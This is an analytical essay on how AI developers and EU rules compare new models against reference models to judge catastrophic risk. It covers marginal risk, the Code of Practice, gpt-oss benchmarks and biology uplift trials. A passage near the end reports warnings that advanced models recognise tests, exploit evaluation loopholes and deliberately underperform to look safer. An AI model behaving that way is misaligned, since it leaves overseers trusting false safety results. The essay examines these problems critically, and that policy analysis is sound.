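When assessing catastrophic risks, developers treat human-level performance as a sign of danger. Anthropic has a threshold for a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, and Google DeepMind has a similar one for teams of its own researchers. Comparing a model with humans measures its capability, but the assessor still has to decide whether that capability is reassuring, like a good radiologist's, or alarming, like a good weapons scientist's.

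### An objection to marginal risk itself

Some critics think AI developers should not use marginal risk to justify their decisions at all. One AI researcher gives the example of a laboratory whose security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The laboratory would not be excused if another were just as careless. The researcher also argues that reasoning about marginal risk discourages cooperation, when developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. A developer can always make its marginal risk look smaller by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. Small increases also add up across companies. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

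The laboratory example is not clear-cut. Williams and colleagues note that people in biosecurity sometimes accept an additional laboratory more readily when others already work with the same virus, though these laboratories face strict regulation that AI developers don't. Their own legal example supports the critic. In it, a man works in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two is enough to make him ill. Each owner can say that the man would have fallen ill without working in that owner's mine, yet courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

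One reply is that the critic misunderstands why people build advanced AI. On this view, developers do so because they think their participation improves the odds of a good outcome, and their reasoning doesn't depend on their marginal risk being small. Anthropic's worry about leaving the field to less careful companies is one such argument. The critic answered that they were objecting to the use of marginal risk as a standard policy concept, whatever individuals' motives.

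Another reply concerned arithmetic. The critic had suggested that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be very roughly a third to a tenth of the total. It can be much smaller. In an invented example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whoever gets there first decides the outcome and has a 10% chance of having made the AI safe. The chance of catastrophe is:

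- with two developers: (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%
- with three developers: (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%

The critic accepted the correction that the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, but it arguably strengthens the objection. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that it adds only 2.88 points given the other two. Together, these contributions come to less than 9 points, while the total risk is over 89. Marginal risk can help one developer judge whether a release makes a difference, but it is a bad way for a government to decide how much total risk to allow.

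### Which baselines have a history of safe use

No AI baseline fully meets EFSA's standard of a history of safe use. Search engines and other tools that predate modern AI come closest, because people, including criminals, have used them for decades and society knows roughly how much harm resulted. Some human work, such as flying airliners, also has a long record. An old process that people call safe only by convention, such as deciding who gets a loan, is more like many traditional foods, which nobody tested either. But millions of people eat those foods and would probably notice a common ill effect, whereas a bad lending decision may never be noticed.

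Recent models, whether from a competitor or the developer itself, are the weakest candidates for a baseline because their records are short. A model with hundreds of millions of users can build a useful record on common harms within months, provided someone collects the data, but a short record provides almost no evidence about rare catastrophes. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is constant, 30 years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 10% a year, and a single year without one would rule out almost nothing. Search has this problem too, but it is far worse for a competitor's model released last spring.

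The safe reference models in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are a partial substitute. A reference model must meet certain conditions before a developer can compare a new model with it.

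## Testing whether an AI model is riskier than its comparator

The EU's safe reference models come from its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which contains the closest thing in AI rules to EFSA's comparison. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

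The *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies to the most advanced models. Developers must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. Under Appendix 2, a developer has fewer duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so a new model might meet this standard for cyberattacks but not for biological risks.

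### The EU's safe reference models

A reference model must either have been on sale before the chapter appeared or have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment. In the second case, its developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the Commission's AI Office. Whoever makes the comparison must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The chapter presumes that developers know enough about their own models, but it presumes this about other models only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

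The exemption for older models is generous. A model that went on sale a week before the chapter appeared can qualify with almost no record of use, let alone a history of safe use. This probably matters less in practice each month. The chapter's lead drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of the time, and a new model that scores no higher than those is now well behind the best. The requirement to know the reference model well also rules out most comparisons with a rival's product.

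A new model is similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to lead to harm.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

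The benchmark condition resembles a statistical test but contains no numbers. Scores count as equal "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also allow for measurement error and gaps in its knowledge with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". EFSA's panel, by contrast, specifies a 90% interval and a method for calculating the limits. The drafters had a reason to leave out a fixed number of points, which would be hard to defend across benchmarks that measure different things. But a developer that picks the benchmarks, the margin and the meaning of "minor" has a lot of control over whether its model counts as riskier.

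A developer whose model qualifies still has to identify the risks and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. The developer no longer has to bring in independent evaluators before release, give outside researchers free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies on every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates that the chapter requires for a developer's most capable models. Most of these exemptions reduce outside scrutiny, so an overoptimistic comparison is less likely to be discovered.

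If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped. During that time, the newer model can stay on sale even though the comparison supporting it is no longer valid, but the developer must still act if it finds the risks unacceptable.

The chapter does not expressly forbid chains, in which a developer clears model B by comparing it with A and then uses B as the reference for C, but the better reading is that they are not allowed. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the rule on lost references treats models like B as having had parts of that assessment "exempted" or "reduced". A developer could reply that B completed every part that applied to it. If the AI Office accepted this, the allowance for minor increases would let the baseline risk rise from one model to the next.

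The chapter makes another comparison with no safety condition. The Code does not require a developer to protect a model against theft if at least one open-weight model is more capable. This makes some sense, because a thief could download the better model instead, but the exemption covers more models each time a stronger open-weight model is released, however dangerous that model is.

No developer appears to have said publicly that it has used the reference-model route. A developer could use the route without the public finding out, because a model that qualifies needs no published summary. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, included a section on the route in a template for companies writing their safety frameworks under the Code.

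### OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other models

OpenAI published a comparison of this general kind in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested both the ordinary model and versions adapted to estimate the most a skilled attacker could get out of it. They compared it with three open-weight models that attackers could already download (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3. The comparison with o3 served as a check on absolute risk, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

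SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four of the biology tests. On average, the adapted gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this part of the study.

Results on OpenAI's other four biology tests were mixed. The adapted model matched Kimi K2 on one, scored slightly higher than DeepSeek on another, and differed from all three open-weight models by no more than noise on a third. It did significantly better than its competitors on the fourth, which asked models to work out why an experiment had failed. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparator, and no version of gpt-oss beat it. None of the models could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

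Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but did not significantly advance what was possible. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They did not adapt the competing models in the same way, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which makes the conclusion more cautious. But some intervals were several points wide, and most tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also warned that risk could creep up across successive open-weight releases.

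The conclusion seems reasonable for that release, but it depends on judging a lead of 3 to 5 points to be small. Wallace and colleagues gave no figure for how large a lead would have been too large. In EFSA's terms, they ran something like a test of difference and then judged equivalence without a formal test.

If the Code's conditions were applied to gpt-oss with o3 as the reference model, the scores would come close to passing. The adapted gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the others. But OpenAI can monitor people who use o3 and cut off their access, and it can do neither once someone has downloaded gpt-oss. The comparison would probably fail because of this difference in safeguards, which benchmark scores don't measure.

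### Trials with people

Unlike a benchmark, which tests a model alone, an uplift trial measures what people can do with the model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with biology work that could be misused. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The main endpoint was completing the three core tasks.

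Four people in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters, raised it to about 2.6 times the internet group's rate, or done anything in between.

Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase task completion but were associated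 with a modest benefit. That is a fair summary if it is not taken to mean that the two groups were equivalent.

Other endpoints made AI look far more helpful. According to METR (2026), o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties before the trial began. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices, ten without a scientific background and 47 with one, on computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. An assessor who had only the benchmark scores or the computer-based study would have expected much more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

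The laboratory result may not hold for newer models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had recorded 56 people as getting a planning step right, but only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that novices mostly lacked hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked in their last attempt. Twelve out of 29 is 41%, so bad advice from the models may explain much of the failure. The models of 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

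Corteva grew its DAS1131 maize in 2020, and EFSA's panel could still rely on the results in 2025 because the maize had not changed. But by the time Hong and colleagues published, six months after their trial ended, developers were already selling newer models.

### How the choice of limit decides the result

An invented trial shows what it would take to settle the question. Suppose 16% of people succeed at a task with a model and 10% succeed without it, a difference of 6 percentage points. For two groups of n people each, an approximate 90% interval is:

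difference ± 1.645 × √[(0.16 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.90) / n]

The results depend on the size of the groups and on the equivalence limit:

| People per group | 90% interval | Difference shown? | Equivalent with a 10-point limit? | Equivalent with a 5-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 to +17 points | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| 500 | +2.5 to +9.5 points | Yes | Yes | Not shown |

With 50 people per group, the trial shows neither a difference nor equivalence. A developer could truthfully report "no significant uplift" even though the trial could not rule out that the model nearly tripled the success rate. With 500 per group, people clearly do better with the model, but it still counts as equivalent to the comparator if the limit is 10 points. If the limit is 5 points, the same data do not show equivalence, and recruiting more people won't help if the true difference is 6. The conclusion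 from the larger trial therefore depends on the limit, which is a good reason to set it before the trial and not to leave it to the developer.

The limit also depends on whether the assessor measures the difference in percentage points or as a ratio. A rough calculation for the 2025 laboratory trial gives a 90% interval of about −8 to +5 percentage points, which would pass a 10-point limit. But when only 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a 10-point limit would allow the success rate to rise to two and a half times that level.

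A better way to choose a limit is to start from the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break risk into parts that experts can estimate, first with little or no AI and then with it:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Six more successes per 100 attempts might be tolerable if each one were a small fraud, and intolerable if each one could start an epidemic. But there is little data on harm that AI has actually caused, so most estimates have to come from expert opinion.

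### What AI assessors cannot yet measure

EFSA's panel can start from the OECD's lists of what to measure in each crop, but AI assessors have no agreed list. The Code calls for relevant benchmarks that are at least state of the art, and lets the developer choose them. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that one team's "robustness claim" may mean something quite different from another's. Murray and colleagues add that a benchmark score may reflect several capabilities at once, and that a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

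*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and closed models, but reports that most current evaluations still do not make these comparisons systematically. The framework, published in November 2026, is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models.

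AI also lacks anything like EFSA's reference varieties. An assessor could run the same tests on ten models already on sale and calculate limits from the spread of results. Those limits would show how much the models vary, but nobody has established that all ten are safe, and each stronger release would widen the limits. Lee and colleagues describe a similar weakness in many claims that an AI system is "no worse than baseline", because nobody formally certified the baseline.

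Unlike the fat content of maize, an AI model's behaviour may change because it is being tested. Tse and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Comparing two models doesn't remove this problem, because if the new model is better than the reference at recognising a test and deliberately does worse on it, it will look safer than it is. The Code's benchmark condition is especially vulnerable because a lower score always counts in the model's favour. The chapter tells developers to use methods that reduce deliberate underperformance in their full evaluations, but a safety margin meant for random error will not correct an error that consistently lowers the score.

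Even an honest model can give misleading scores. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biology tests because it refused to answer, while the adapted version beat the expert baseline. For an open-weight model, the adapted version's score is more relevant because attackers can remove the refusals.

### When to test again

Because models and the ways people use them keep changing, a comparison can go out of date quickly. Tse and colleagues propose "delta evaluation triggers", which are changes that oblige a developer to re-test whatever they affect. The triggers are material changes to:

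- the training data
- the methods used to refine the model after its main training
- the model's architecture
- its ability to use tools or act as an agent
- the way the developer releases it

The last trigger is a useful addition because the same model can pose different risks depending on who has access to it. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then more broadly through its own service, and finally as open weights. Under the proposal, a developer that released a model this way would have to re-test the affected parts.

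The triggers depend on what counts as a "material" change, and Tse and colleagues set no figure for that either. A developer could also make many small changes without activating a trigger, so they suggest that developers periodically review whether capabilities have risen enough across successive releases to justify a different threshold. A developer also can't re-test versions of an open-weight model that other people have modified and not shared with it, so it has to test for the worst plausible modifications before release.
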